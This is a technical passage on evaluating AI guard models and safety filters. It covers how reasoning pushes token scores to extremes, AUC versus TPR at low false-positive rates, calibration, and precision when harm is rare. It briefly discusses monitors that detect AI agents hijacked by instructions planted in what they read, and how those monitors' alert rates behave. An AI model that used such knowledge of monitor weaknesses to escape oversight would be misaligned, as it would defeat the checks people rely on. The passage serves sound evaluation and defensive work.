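On BeaverTails, QwQ's scores after reasoning were barely better than chance at picking out the flagged items most likely to be harmful. On OpenAI Moderation, they were worse than chance. They were better on ToxicChat, but still much worse than the scores without reasoning.

CovidQA is the exception that Chegini and colleagues discuss. With reasoning, QwQ had an FPR of only 2.4% on this set, which meant that few false alarms shared the top scores with real hallucinations. K2-Think and the DeepSeek model also did much better with reasoning, but both Lynx models did worse. A low FPR at the ordinary threshold is therefore a useful sign that reasoning may not hurt at 1% FPR, but not a guarantee.

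### The same effect outside safety

Models that rank search results behave similarly. *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (2025) reports that a model that reasoned before scoring each passage's relevance from 0 to 1 gave almost no scores between 0.1 and 0.9. When the same model had to skip its reasoning, 21.4% of its scores fell in that range. Differences in training can't explain the change, because the model was the same.

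Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models grade answers from 1 to 9 and read the probability of each grade. On one benchmark, with grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's grade distributions had an average standard deviation of 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. They attribute the narrowing in smaller models to the models committing to one line of reasoning.

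They also tested how often the better of two answers received the higher average grade, counting a tie as half. For Llama 3.1 8B, dropping the reasoning raised this rate from 72.7% to 79.3%. But reasoning helped when small models compared two answers directly. On another benchmark, Prometheus 2 7B chose correctly 75.4% of the time with reasoning and 33.4% without. An evaluator who asks a small model which of two messages is more harmful should therefore test it with and without reasoning.

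### Stated confidence after reasoning

Reasoning affected stated confidence differently from token scores. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B for a label and a confidence from 0 to 100, then computed TPR at 1% FPR once from the token scores and once from the stated confidence.

| Score | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Token score | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

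On average, stated confidence improved with reasoning but still caught only about half as much as the token score did without reasoning. OpenAI Moderation was the only test set where stated confidence with reasoning beat the token score, catching 29.0% compared with 23.2%. Without reasoning, stated confidence caught nothing at 1% FPR on five of the nine test sets, including XSTest, where the token score caught 94.9%.

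The two kinds of score ranked items similarly overall, with average rank correlations of 0.86 with reasoning off and 0.81 with it on. But these correlations cover every item, while TPR at 1% FPR depends on the few highest-scoring harmless items, where ties between stated numbers are the biggest problem.

Asking for a number also changed the token scores. With reasoning on, QwQ's token scores caught 8.1% under the ordinary prompt, about half the 16.8% in the table. The table compares token scores and stated confidence fairly because both come from the same prompt, but neither row shows how the classifier performs with the ordinary prompt.

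### Averaging the two modes

One remedy is to run the model both with and without reasoning and average the two token scores. When the score after reasoning is almost exactly 0 or 1, the average ranks everything the model flags after reasoning above everything it passes, and the score without reasoning determines the order within each group. Averaging can therefore remove false alarms that the model raises without reasoning, and it restores distinctions that reasoning erased.

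On CovidQA, Chegini and colleagues found that averaging raised QwQ's TPR at 1% FPR to 79.2%, above the 70.6% with reasoning alone. The results on the safety task were more modest:

| Model | TPR at 1% FPR, off | On | Averaged | Accuracy, off | On | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 21.7% | 3.5% | 20.0% | 54.5% | 65.8% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.8% | 29.5% | 31.9% | 80.0% | 77.7% | 79.0% |
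| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.5% | 21.7% | 34.3% | 78.6% | 78.9% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32.6% | 30.4% | 33.9% | 79.4% | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.1% | 24.1% | 33.0% | 80.5% | 81.8% | 82.2% |

Averaging the scores with and without reasoning mostly restored recall to about its level without reasoning, and accuracy was close to or above that of the better mode. A deployer who already pays for reasoning would pay little more for the extra pass.

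The AUC of the averaged score measures the combined system, not the reasoning classifier alone. Thresholding the average at 0.5 reproduces nearly all of the reasoning classifier's labels, but only because the average includes that classifier's verdict, v.

### Prompts that demand certainty

Chegini and colleagues also told models to answer "unsafe" only if their certainty reached a set threshold, which ranged from 60% to 99%. With reasoning on, requiring 90% certainty on ToxicChat raised QwQ's TPR at 1% FPR from 21.5% to 40.1% and K2-Think's from 35.9% to 55.0%. The gains were smaller or absent with reasoning off, but the models still did better overall without reasoning.

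The new wording must have changed the ranking, even though the instruction reads like a stricter threshold. The researchers set the threshold to give an FPR of 1% in each condition, so a stricter threshold alone could not have produced these gains. An AUC measured with the certainty prompt therefore describes a different classifier from the original.

Small differences between conditions may mean little, because Chegini and colleagues scored each item from a single reasoning path and another run could give somewhat different figures. In the paper's main results, QwQ gets 19.3% and K2-Think 31.8% on ToxicChat with reasoning and no certainty requirement, a few points below the starting values in this experiment.

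### Evidence from newer guard models

All the models in *Reasoning's Razor* date from 2025 or earlier. Two 2026 papers by Na found similar losses in guard models trained to reason. In the first, a reasoning guard caught 10.1% of harmful items at 1% FPR, while a smaller classifier that outputs only a label caught 44.8%. The two models had different architectures, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

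In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) then examined a guard for text and images. After reasoning, 99.8% of its verdict-token scores were at 0 or 1, and the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall at 1% FPR. These guards and Chegini and colleagues' fine-tuned model were all trained on data from the GuardReasoner family, so the results are not fully independent.

Averaging over many reasoning paths would solve the problem for the invented version of filter A, but it might add little for the image-and-text guard. When Na sampled that guard's reasoning again, only 2.5% of text verdicts and 7.8% of image verdicts changed. The guard usually gave the same answer with near certainty whichever path it took. Its activations still contained a useful ranking. A simple discriminant fitted to them at the verdict position, which like any probe is a new classifier, had an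 AUC of 0.909 on text and 0.750 on images.

Reasoning has not consistently improved accuracy either. In a controlled comparison, Na trained the same Llama 3.2 1B model with and without written reasoning and got an F1 score of 81.35 with it and 81.42 without it. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested Gemini, Claude and GPT models on detecting attacks hidden in prompts, with small reasoning budgets. Every model had a higher F1 without reasoning.

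In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model that can decide when to reason. Its average F1 was 89.3 with reasoning off, 89.7 with reasoning always on and 90.3 when the guard chose. Those figures evaluate its verdicts, but its token scores could be harder to rank when it chooses. For example, an obvious threat might score 0.97 without reasoning, while a borderline harmless message scores 0.9999 after the guard reasons about it and wrongly flags it as a threat. The harmless message would then rank above the real threat. An evaluator should compute AUC separately for items with and without reasoning, as well as for all items together.

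A guard can also write a grade after its reasoning. In *CourtGuard* (2026), language models debate whether an input is harmful, and a judge model then rates the regulatory threat and the practical threat, each from 1 to 3. The total runs from 2 to 6, where 4 is borderline and 5 or more is unsafe. An evaluator can compute AUC from the totals without token probabilities, but there are only five possible totals, so many inputs tie and only four thresholds separate them.

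## How published tests of safety filters handle missing scores

Published comparisons of safety filters often mix systems that return scores with systems that return only labels. Evaluators then have to either leave the label-only systems out of the AUC or AUPRC column or compare all the systems on labels.

### The first Llama Guard evaluation

Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe training the model to begin every answer with "safe" or "unsafe" so that they could read a score from the first token. They used AUPRC to compare it with two moderation services, OpenAI's and Perspective. Both services return a probability for each of several categories of harm, and the researchers took the highest as the overall score.

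Two other systems, GPT-4 and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, returned no probabilities. Inan and colleagues left both out of the main results and compared all five systems in an appendix, at a threshold of 0.5. These are the results for classifying prompts:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.880 | 0.864 | 0.872 | 0.945 |
| GPT-4 | 0.717 | 0.947 | 0.816 | – |
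| Azure | 0.788 | 0.515 | 0.623 | – |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.874 | 0.250 | 0.389 | 0.764 |
| Perspective | 0.817 | 0.219 | 0.346 | 0.728 |

The test favored Llama Guard, which was trained on the other three-quarters of the same dataset, labeled under the same policy. On a dataset that OpenAI had labeled, OpenAI's service had a slightly higher AUPRC than Llama Guard, 0.856 compared with 0.847.

Inan and colleagues left Azure's AUPRC blank because they considered average precision infeasible without a probability, but they could have computed it from Azure's severity ratings. The service rates the severity of each category with a whole number from 0 to 6. AUPRC needs only an ordering, and the highest severity across categories gives one, though with many ties. The paper instead turned the ratings into labels, using the cutoff that worked best on each dataset. GPT-4's AUPRC is harder to compute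 because a one-word verdict gives no such ordering.

### What a threshold of 0.5 hides

OpenAI's moderation service looks very weak by F1, scoring 0.389. About 48% of the prompts were harmful, so a filter that flagged every prompt would have scored 0.65. Some threshold other than 0.5 must therefore give the service a higher F1 on this test set.

The moderation service's AUPRC, which gives a better picture of how it ranks prompts, is 0.764 when computed from its scores. The formula for AUPRC from labels gives only 0.58 for the service, based on its precision and recall, and 0.70 for GPT-4. Filling in the missing AUPRCs from labels would therefore have put GPT-4 well ahead of the service. The service's actual AUPRC is higher than GPT-4's 0.70, although GPT-4's would probably also rise if its scores were available.

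The low F1 may also not reflect the results that the service's users got, because Inan and colleagues applied the 0.5 threshold to the probabilities, while OpenAI also returned its own overall verdict.

### AUC limits for GPT-4 and Llama Guard

The appendix doesn't list false positive rates, but a reader can work them out. If π is the share of items that are harmful, then

FPR = TPR × (1 − precision) / precision × π / (1 − π)

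The full dataset has 13,997 prompts, of which 7,228 are safe, so the harmful share, π, is 0.484. In a sample of 1,000 prompts with that share, 484 would be harmful and GPT-4 would catch 458 of them. Its precision is 0.717, so it would flag 639 prompts in all, including 181 of the 516 safe ones. Its FPR is therefore about 0.35.

This assumes that the test set has the same share of harmful prompts as the full dataset. Inan and colleagues randomly chose a quarter of the data for testing, about 3,500 prompts, so the shares are unlikely to differ by more than 1.5 percentage points. Within that range, GPT-4's FPR would be between 0.33 and 0.37. The category results are consistent with a random split. All five recall figures for guns and illegal weapons are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the test set has 35 such prompts, compared with about 41 expected from a quarter of the full dataset's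 166.

With both rates known, the limits for a concave ROC curve follow:

| System | TPR | Approximate FPR | Limits on AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.88–0.97 |
| GPT-4 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.80–0.96 |
| Azure | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.69–0.87 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.61–0.93 |
| Perspective | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.59–0.90 |

The ranges for Llama Guard and GPT-4 overlap between 0.88 and 0.96, so these labels aren't enough to tell which of the two ranks prompts better. GPT-4 flagged far more harmless prompts but missed fewer harmful ones, and a stricter threshold might have given it a better balance. The comparison is less uncertain for classifying responses, where the ranges overlap only slightly, at about 0.88 to 0.97 for Llama Guard and 0.79 to 0.91 for GPT-4.

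A concave curve through GPT-4's operating point could have an AUPRC anywhere from about 0.71 to 0.97. Llama Guard's AUPRC is 0.945, so GPT-4's could be higher or lower.

Judging by labels alone, OpenAI's service could be a better ranker than Llama Guard, because its upper limit of 0.93 is above Llama Guard's lower limit of 0.88. Its scores give an AUPRC of 0.764, which makes that very unlikely.

### Checking the limits against published AUCs

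These limits assume that the ROC curve is concave, which readers can't verify from yes-or-no labels. Some evaluations publish both AUC and label-based measures, so readers can check how well the limits would have worked.

IBM's *Granite Guardian* (2024) introduces guard models that answer "Yes" or "No" and compares them with versions of Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. For its own models, it scores each verdict by adding up the probabilities of the matching tokens among the top 20. The matching is loose, since any token that contains "yes" or "no" counts. The paper calculates precision, recall and F1 from the generated words, and AUC from the probabilities.

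About 41% of the combined test set is harmful if it includes every dataset listed. The limits in the third column of the table are calculated from the published precision and recall. The fourth column gives their midpoint, which is the estimate called A in the discussion of single operating points.

| Model | F1 | Limits from labels | Midpoint | Published AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 0.758 | 0.80–0.92 | 0.86 | 0.871 |
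| Llama Guard 2 8B | 0.723 | 0.78–0.94 | 0.86 | 0.841 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.710 | 0.77–0.94 | 0.86 | 0.826 |
| Llama Guard 7B | 0.659 | 0.74–0.94 | 0.84 | 0.824 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.656 | 0.73–0.90 | 0.81 | 0.796 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 0.674 | 0.71–0.84 | 0.77 | 0.782 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.438 | 0.63–0.94 | 0.78 | 0.772 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.404 | 0.62–0.96 | 0.79 | 0.753 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.421 | 0.63–0.95 | 0.79 | 0.748 |

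All nine published AUCs fall within the limits. The midpoint is off by 0.02 on average and by at most about 0.04, while balanced accuracy, the lower limit, is too low by 0.09 on average. These results are encouraging for anyone who has only labels, though they come from nine models on one mixture of datasets.

The midpoint is less reliable for ranking filters. Unrounded midpoints put the first five models in the right order but reverse the order of the last four, whose AUCs are within 0.034 of each other.

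F1 can be a worse guide on a single dataset. On ToxicChat, the set of real user prompts, ShieldGemma 27B had the lowest F1 of the nine models, 0.177, but the third-highest AUC, 0.880. Llama Guard 3 8B had a higher F1, 0.542, but a slightly lower AUC, 0.865. About 13% of the prompts in that version of the test were harmful, so flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of 0.23, higher than ShieldGemma's. ShieldGemma ranked the prompts fairly well but flagged very few of the harmful ones.

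The comparison may have been unfair to ShieldGemma, because the evaluators gave it only its "Dangerous Content" policy on datasets that cover many other harms. That choice could have lowered both its AUC and its F1.

### Ranking filters by F1

A more recent comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, avoids scores. It covers guard models released as late as June 2026. NVIDIA, whose models are among those tested, was a partner in the project, though Artificial Analysis says it carried out the analysis independently.

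Every system judged all 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. Where a model had its own template or interface, the testers used it unchanged. Some models expect the user to supply a policy, so the testers wrote a broad one for each format and used it for all three datasets. They ran the models at a temperature of 0 and converted every answer, whether JSON, "harmful" or "yes", to safe or unsafe. The main ranking is by F1, averaged over the three datasets with equal weight.

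There is a good case for this design because it measures the decisions a customer would get by following each developer's instructions. It can also include reasoning models and closed services on equal terms, without deciding which token to read. An AUC column would have had gaps, or would have mixed token scores with balanced accuracy.

Artificial Analysis ranks the filters it tested by F1, which depends only on the label each filter gives. A low F1 could therefore mean that a filter orders examples poorly or just that its threshold is unsuitable. The ranking doesn't use the numerical scores that OpenAI's moderation service returns, or the scores that Artificial Analysis asked two general-purpose models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, to write next to their labels.

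Average F1 also combines datasets with very different shares of harmful prompts. If filter A had its usual TPR of 0.80 and FPR of 0.10 on both datasets, its F1 would be 0.83 on XSTest, where 44% of prompts are unsafe, and 0.51 on ToxicChat, where about 7% are toxic. Artificial Analysis partly addresses this by also charting each system's recall and specificity (one minus FPR). From those two figures for one dataset, a reader can calculate balanced accuracy and the limits on AUC, neither of which can be calculated from F1 alone.

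In *GuardSet-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 filters on rules from fields such as finance, law and education. They reported F1, recall and FPR. They rejected AUPRC because many commercial filters expose no score and because there is no clear evidence that token probabilities from guard models are calibrated.

The first reason is valid for services that return only a verdict. The second isn't a reason to reject AUPRC, because AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores.

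Their results also show that labels can reveal little about a filter that flags very few items. On the finance items, Azure's recall was 0.00. If its FPR was also zero, its operating point was (0, 0). Every ROC curve passes through that point, so the labels would contain no information about how Azure ranks those items.

### How well calibrated guard models are

Kang and colleagues were right to doubt calibration. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine open guard models on public datasets of prompts and responses. They computed token scores and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

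Every model had an average gap of more than 10 percentage points. For prompts, the averages ranged from 14.4 points for WildGuard to 28.5 for the first Llama Guard. For responses, they ranged from 11.4 for MD-Judge to 28.0 for a Llama model trained on the HarmBench dataset. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with at least 90% confidence. A token score of 0.95 therefore doesn't reliably mean a 95% chance of harm.

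Liu and colleagues then tried three corrections: temperature scaling, contextual calibration and batch calibration. Contextual calibration gives the model an empty input to measure how far it leans towards one verdict, then cancels that lean. Batch calibration does the same, but measures the lean from the model's average prediction over a set of unlabeled items.

The other two add the same constant to every item's log-odds, which can change many labels but, like temperature scaling, leaves the AUC on a given dataset unchanged.

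Llama Guard 3 gave a blank prompt a 90.5% probability of being safe. Contextual calibration moves the blank prompt to 50%, which adds 2.25 to the log-odds of harm for every message. The model then flags any message whose original token score was above 0.095. WildGuard gave the blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so its threshold on the original score falls to 0.005.

This probably explains why contextual calibration made WildGuard worse, raising its average gap for prompts from 14.4 to 24.1 points. The gap almost disappeared on SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is harmful, but rose from 33.8 to 58.7 points on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are harmless. A filter that flagged nearly everything with high confidence would produce this pattern.

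Another of their experiments found a problem that could lower AUC itself. They replaced every response with a blank space, so that all the responses were equally harmless, and asked three versions of Llama Guard to judge them. Llama Guard 3 still gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% when the user's prompt was safe and only 16.4% when it was unsafe, because it was partly judging the prompt. A polite refusal of a dangerous request could therefore score as more harmful than a mildly harmful answer to an innocent question, and changing the threshold would not correct that order.

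### What current guard models output

Liu and colleagues could use token scores because the models were open. Several newer guard models are also open, so their token scores are available, but their documentation often doesn't mention a score.

| Model | Answer | Main measures its developer reported |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with a category | F1 |
| Granite Guardian | Yes or no, with optional reasoning in newer versions | AUC, AUPRC and F1 (version 3.0) |
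| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | Safe or unsafe, with optional categories and reasoning | Accuracy, F1 and FPR |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Whatever format the policy requests, after reasoning | Accuracy |

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe, which gives the model two operating points. Strict mode flags everything that loose mode flags, so the labels form a three-level score. An evaluator can code safe as 0, controversial as 1 and unsafe as 2, then compute an AUC with fewer ties than two labels would produce.

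The Qwen3Guard technical report gives only F1, and its averaging method favors Qwen3Guard. For each dataset, it uses the better score from Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes, while a rival, PolyGuard-Qwen, has only one operating point. On English prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model averages 90.0, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard-Qwen. If one mode were used for all seven datasets, Qwen3Guard's average would be 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), both below PolyGuard-Qwen's. Choosing a mode for each dataset is defensible if a deployer would do the same, since some datasets follow stricter policies than others.

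Reading a token score from Qwen3Guard also takes more care because it has three verdicts instead of two. If it gives "safe" a probability of 0.40, "controversial" 0.35 and "unsafe" 0.25, greedy decoding writes "safe" and strict mode passes the message. But the other two verdicts add up to 0.60, so a threshold of 0.5 on their sum would flag the message and wouldn't reproduce the strict label.

A second variant, Qwen3Guard-Stream, has an added component, called a classification head, that classifies the text at each token as a model writes the response. Its scores don't depend on a verdict token, but to compute AUC over whole responses, an evaluator would have to combine each response's scores into one, for example by taking the highest.

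IBM's model card for an earlier version of Granite Guardian had sample code that returned a probability of risk, calculated from the top 20 tokens. The sample code for version 3.3 in IBM's newer documentation still requests 20 log probabilities but extracts only the word inside the model's "score" tags, so it prints "yes" instead of a probability. An evaluator can still calculate the probability, but has to use the log probabilities at the word between the tags, since "yes" or "no" is no longer the first token.

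**Nemotron.** NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) reports accuracy and F1 to two decimals. Together with the share of harmful items, those two figures are enough to find an operating point. If e is the error rate, one minus accuracy, then

share of all items correctly flagged = F1 × e / (2 × (1 − F1))

On XSTest prompts, accuracy and F1 are both 0.85, so the share of prompts that are true positives is 0.425. If NVIDIA used all 450 prompts, 44.4% of them harmful, the TPR is about 0.96 and the FPR about 0.24. AUC is then between roughly 0.86 and 0.98. Rounding affects the two rates by several percentage points but hardly affects the lower limit on AUC.

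NVIDIA also estimated false positive rates on three general-purpose image benchmarks, assuming that everything in them is safe. The rate was 3% on MMMU, a set of exam-style questions. Pairing this rate with recall from a set of harmful images and treating the result as one operating point would be a mistake, because the AUC limits calculated from it would describe how well the model separates attacks from exam questions. That task is far easier than separating harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

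gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about a policy that the user writes. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts it with models that provide a confidence score, and suggests answers such as a single 0 or 1. One sample format includes a written confidence of "high", which would give an evaluator at most a few levels to rank. TechInformed reports that OpenAI evaluated the model on accuracy across multiple policies, which is also calculated from labels. The weights are open, so an evaluator can read the probabilities of the answers 0 and 1, but the model reasons first, which pushes many of these probabilities towards the extremes.

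### Software that drops the score

Even when a model's probabilities are available, the software around it may discard them. Any-guardrail, a library from Mozilla.ai, gives different guard models a common interface that includes a score field. According to its *Llama Guard* documentation, this field is always empty for Llama Guard 3, the successor to the model whose first-token probability Inan and colleagues used as a score. The library also leaves the field empty for *gpt-oss-safeguard*, on the grounds that the model gives a discrete verdict.

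*Nemotron Content Safety* returns no score and treats an answer with no readable verdict as unsafe. This is cautious for a deployed filter, but in a test it counts formatting errors as false alarms on harmless items and as correct detections on harmful ones. An evaluator should count unreadable answers separately.

Anyone who wants an AUC for these models has to run them directly instead of through the library. *TWGuard* calculates AUPRC from the log probability of the model's first token, as Inan and colleagues did with the original Llama Guard.

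## False alarms and rare harms: what AUC leaves out

Knowing that filter A has an AUC of 0.916 isn't enough to predict how many of its flags will be correct, because that depends on the threshold and on how common harmful messages are, neither of which affects AUC.

### Precision when harm is rare

Half the items in filter A's test set are harmful. In real traffic the share might be 1%, so 10,000 messages would include 100 harmful ones and 9,900 harmless ones.

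| Filter and rule | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary threshold | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| A, only items scoring 0.97 | 50 | 198 | 20.2% |
| B, ordinary threshold | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| B, a random fifth of its flags | 16 | 198 | 7.5% |

A deployer who finds 990 false alarms too many can make filter A stricter and almost triple its precision. Filter B gives everything it flags the same score, so the only way to cut its false alarms is to discard flags at random. That discards correct flags at the same rate, so precision doesn't improve.

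With π again for the share of harmful items,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) applied this formula to detectors of AI agents hijacked by instructions planted in the material they read. In the eleven earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share. One of their own detectors had an AUC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one, and only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct.

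AlignmentCheck is a released monitor that asks a language model whether each of an agent's actions pursues a goal the user didn't set. In one test, by its own yes/no rule, it flagged 84.7% of attacked sessions and 22.1% of the others. At those rates, 79% of its flags would be correct if half of all sessions were attacked, but only 7.3% would be correct if 2% were attacked.

Precision also depends on the kind of harmless item. The detector with the AUC of 0.879 would have a precision of 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if they were all "hard negatives", which are harder to tell from attacks.

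The same problem affects predictions of violence by people awaiting trial. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) estimates that a tool with an AUC of 0.70 has a precision of about 70% when half the people go on to be violent, and about 10% when 3% do. The 10% figure may be too high, because the formula gives only 7% if the threshold is the same in both cases.

### AUC as an average over review budgets

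Some deployers have a fixed number of reviewers instead of a fixed threshold. They rank messages by score and check as many as they can from the top. Gulati and Wunder prove an identity that connects AUC to this situation. Restated for harmful messages instead of wrong answers, it reads:

average recall over all review budgets = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUC

A budget here is the share of all messages that reviewers check. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, gives the same formula for screening programs.

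If the review budget is equally likely to be any share of the messages, average recall is π/2 + (1 − π) × AUC, where π is the fraction of messages that are harmful. Reviewers reach a harmful message when the budget is larger than the share of messages ranked above it, so average recall equals the average share of messages ranked below a harmful one. On average, half of the harmful messages rank below it, and the share of harmless messages that do is the AUC.

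Filter A's average recall is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.916 = 0.708 on its test set, and would be 0.912 if 1% of messages were harmful. Both averages give budgets of 80% to 85% of messages the same weight as budgets of 0 to 5%, although a company that can read 80% of its messages has little need for a filter.

AUC can hide large differences between filters. Suppose reviewers can check 50 of the 10,000 messages. Filter A gives 248 messages its top score, 50 of them harmful, so a random 50 of these would include about 10 harmful ones. An improved filter that ranked the 50 harmful messages above the other 198 would let the reviewers find all 50, but its AUC would be only 0.921 instead of 0.916. In a real example, Gulati and Wunder's probe for Qwen2.5 caught more errors than the token score at a 5% budget, though its AUC was no higher.

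### Partial AUC and expected cost

Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of zero to a chosen limit. Dividing it by that limit gives the average TPR over the range.

| FPR range | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 0 to 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 0 to 1 (ordinary AUC) | 0.916 | 0.85 |

Filter A's advantage is much clearer at low false-positive rates, where it catches about three times as much as filter B. Partial AUC uses the same scores as ordinary AUC, but the evaluator also has to justify the upper limit on the false-positive rate.

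A deployer who can say how bad each kind of error is can calculate the expected cost instead:

cost per message = π × (1 − TPR) × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

Suppose each false alarm adds 1 penalty point and each miss adds 20. Over 10,000 messages, filter A gets 20 × 20 + 990 = 1,390 points at its ordinary threshold and 50 × 20 + 198 = 1,198 at its strict one, so the strict threshold is better. If each miss adds 50 points instead, the ordinary threshold is better, with 1,990 points compared with 2,698. Filter B gets the same total as filter A's ordinary threshold in both cases.

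Filter A's ordinary threshold is its best whenever a miss is between about 26 and 99 times as bad as a false alarm. In that range, the two filters are equally good, even though their AUCs are 0.916 and 0.85.

Elder concludes in *AUC* that "AUC should never be used." Elder's example is a bank that needs the profit from five to seven good customers to cover one default. AUC includes thresholds that would make sense only if a default mattered less than losing a good customer. This is a good reason for the bank not to choose a model by AUC, but a weaker one for someone who publishes a guard model without knowing who will use it or how serious each kind of error will be for them.

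### Hand's objection and the replies

Hand made the deeper criticism that AUC weighs misses against false alarms differently for different classifiers. The best threshold depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. An evaluator who doesn't know this ratio can average the lowest achievable loss over many ratios, but has to decide how much weight each one gets. Hand showed that AUC corresponds to a set of weights that comes from the classifier's own scores.

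Filter A gives a score of 0.7 to 38 test items, 30 harmful and 8 harmless. Flagging these items prevents 30 misses and adds 8 false alarms, so it breaks even if a miss is 8/30, or about 0.27, times as bad as a false alarm. Each score has its own break-even ratio, weighted by the share of items with that score.

| Filter | Score | Break-even ratio (miss to false alarm) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
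| A | 0.97 | 0.04 | 26% |
| A | 0.7 | 0.27 | 19% |
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 10% |
| A | 0.2 | 3.3 | 13% |
| A | 0.02 | 15 | 32% |
| B | 0.9 | 0.125 | 45% |
| B | 0.1 | 4.5 | 55% |

If the losses from a miss and a false alarm always add up to 1, the weighted average of the lowest achievable loss is 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC). That is 0.042 for filter A and 0.075 for filter B. But filter A's figure gives a weight of 32% to the case where a miss is 15 times as bad as a false alarm, while filter B's gives that case no weight. How bad a miss is depends on the messages and the people who receive them, not on which filter someone is testing. Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimeters, then deciding who is taller by comparing the numbers.

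Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. The default weights are highest where the two errors are equally bad and fall to zero at the extremes. H runs from 0 for a useless classifier to 1 for a perfect one. On the test set, filter A has an H of 0.60 and filter B 0.54. Unlike AUC, H changes with the share of harmful items.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that Hand's result depends on assuming that users always pick the best threshold for their costs. Users may not know the best threshold, or the one that is best on a validation set may not be best in use. If the threshold is instead the score of a randomly chosen item, and every split of the total cost between the two errors is equally likely, then expected cost falls linearly as AUC rises, and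 the cost weights are the same for all classifiers. They also show that H is a variant of an older measure, the area under the cost curve, and that its default weights are no less arbitrary than equal ones.

The reply removes the inconsistency, but nobody would set a safety filter's threshold by picking a message at random. *ROC Curves in Cost Space* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2013) offers a more purposeful rule that also leads to AUC. The user flags a share of items equal to the cost of a miss divided by the combined cost of a miss and a false alarm. This rule is also unrealistic for rare harms. If the two errors were equally bad, it would flag half of all traffic even when only 1% of messages were harmful.

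Neither side disputes that AUC measures ranking. The objection is to using it to summarize how bad the consequences of a filter's decisions will be.

### How many harmless items a low FPR requires

TPR at 1% FPR avoids most of these problems because it describes a threshold that a deployer might use. Chegini and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others on privacy attacks that recommends even lower FPRs, below 0.1%. Measuring TPR at such low FPRs requires far more harmless test items than measuring AUC does.

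With 100 harmless items, each false alarm adds 1 percentage point to the measured false positive rate (FPR), so the set is too small to measure an FPR of 0.1%. If one of the 100 is flagged, the 95% confidence interval for the true FPR runs from 0.03% to 5.4%.

Making the threshold as strict as the data allow doesn't solve this. Suppose the evaluator sets it at the highest score among n harmless items, so that none is flagged. The true FPR still exceeds a target α if all n items happen to miss the top-scoring fraction α of harmless traffic, which has a probability of (1 − α)ⁿ. For 100 items and a target of 1%, that is 37%. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) turns this into a minimum sample size, where δ is the risk of exceeding the target that the evaluator will accept:

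n = log δ / log(1 − α), rounded up

If the threshold is set at one of the harmless items' scores, at least 299 harmless items are needed to be 95% confident (δ = 0.05) that the false positive rate (FPR) is at most 1%, and at least 2,995 for an FPR of 0.1%. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that if setting the threshold at the highest of these scores can't guarantee the target FPR at that confidence level, no lower score can.

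*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a looser guarantee that the true FPR is at most the target plus √(log(2/δ) / (2n)). This margin is almost 14 percentage points for n = 100 items, and reducing it to one point takes about 18,400 items. The margin is wide because the inequality behind it covers every threshold at once.

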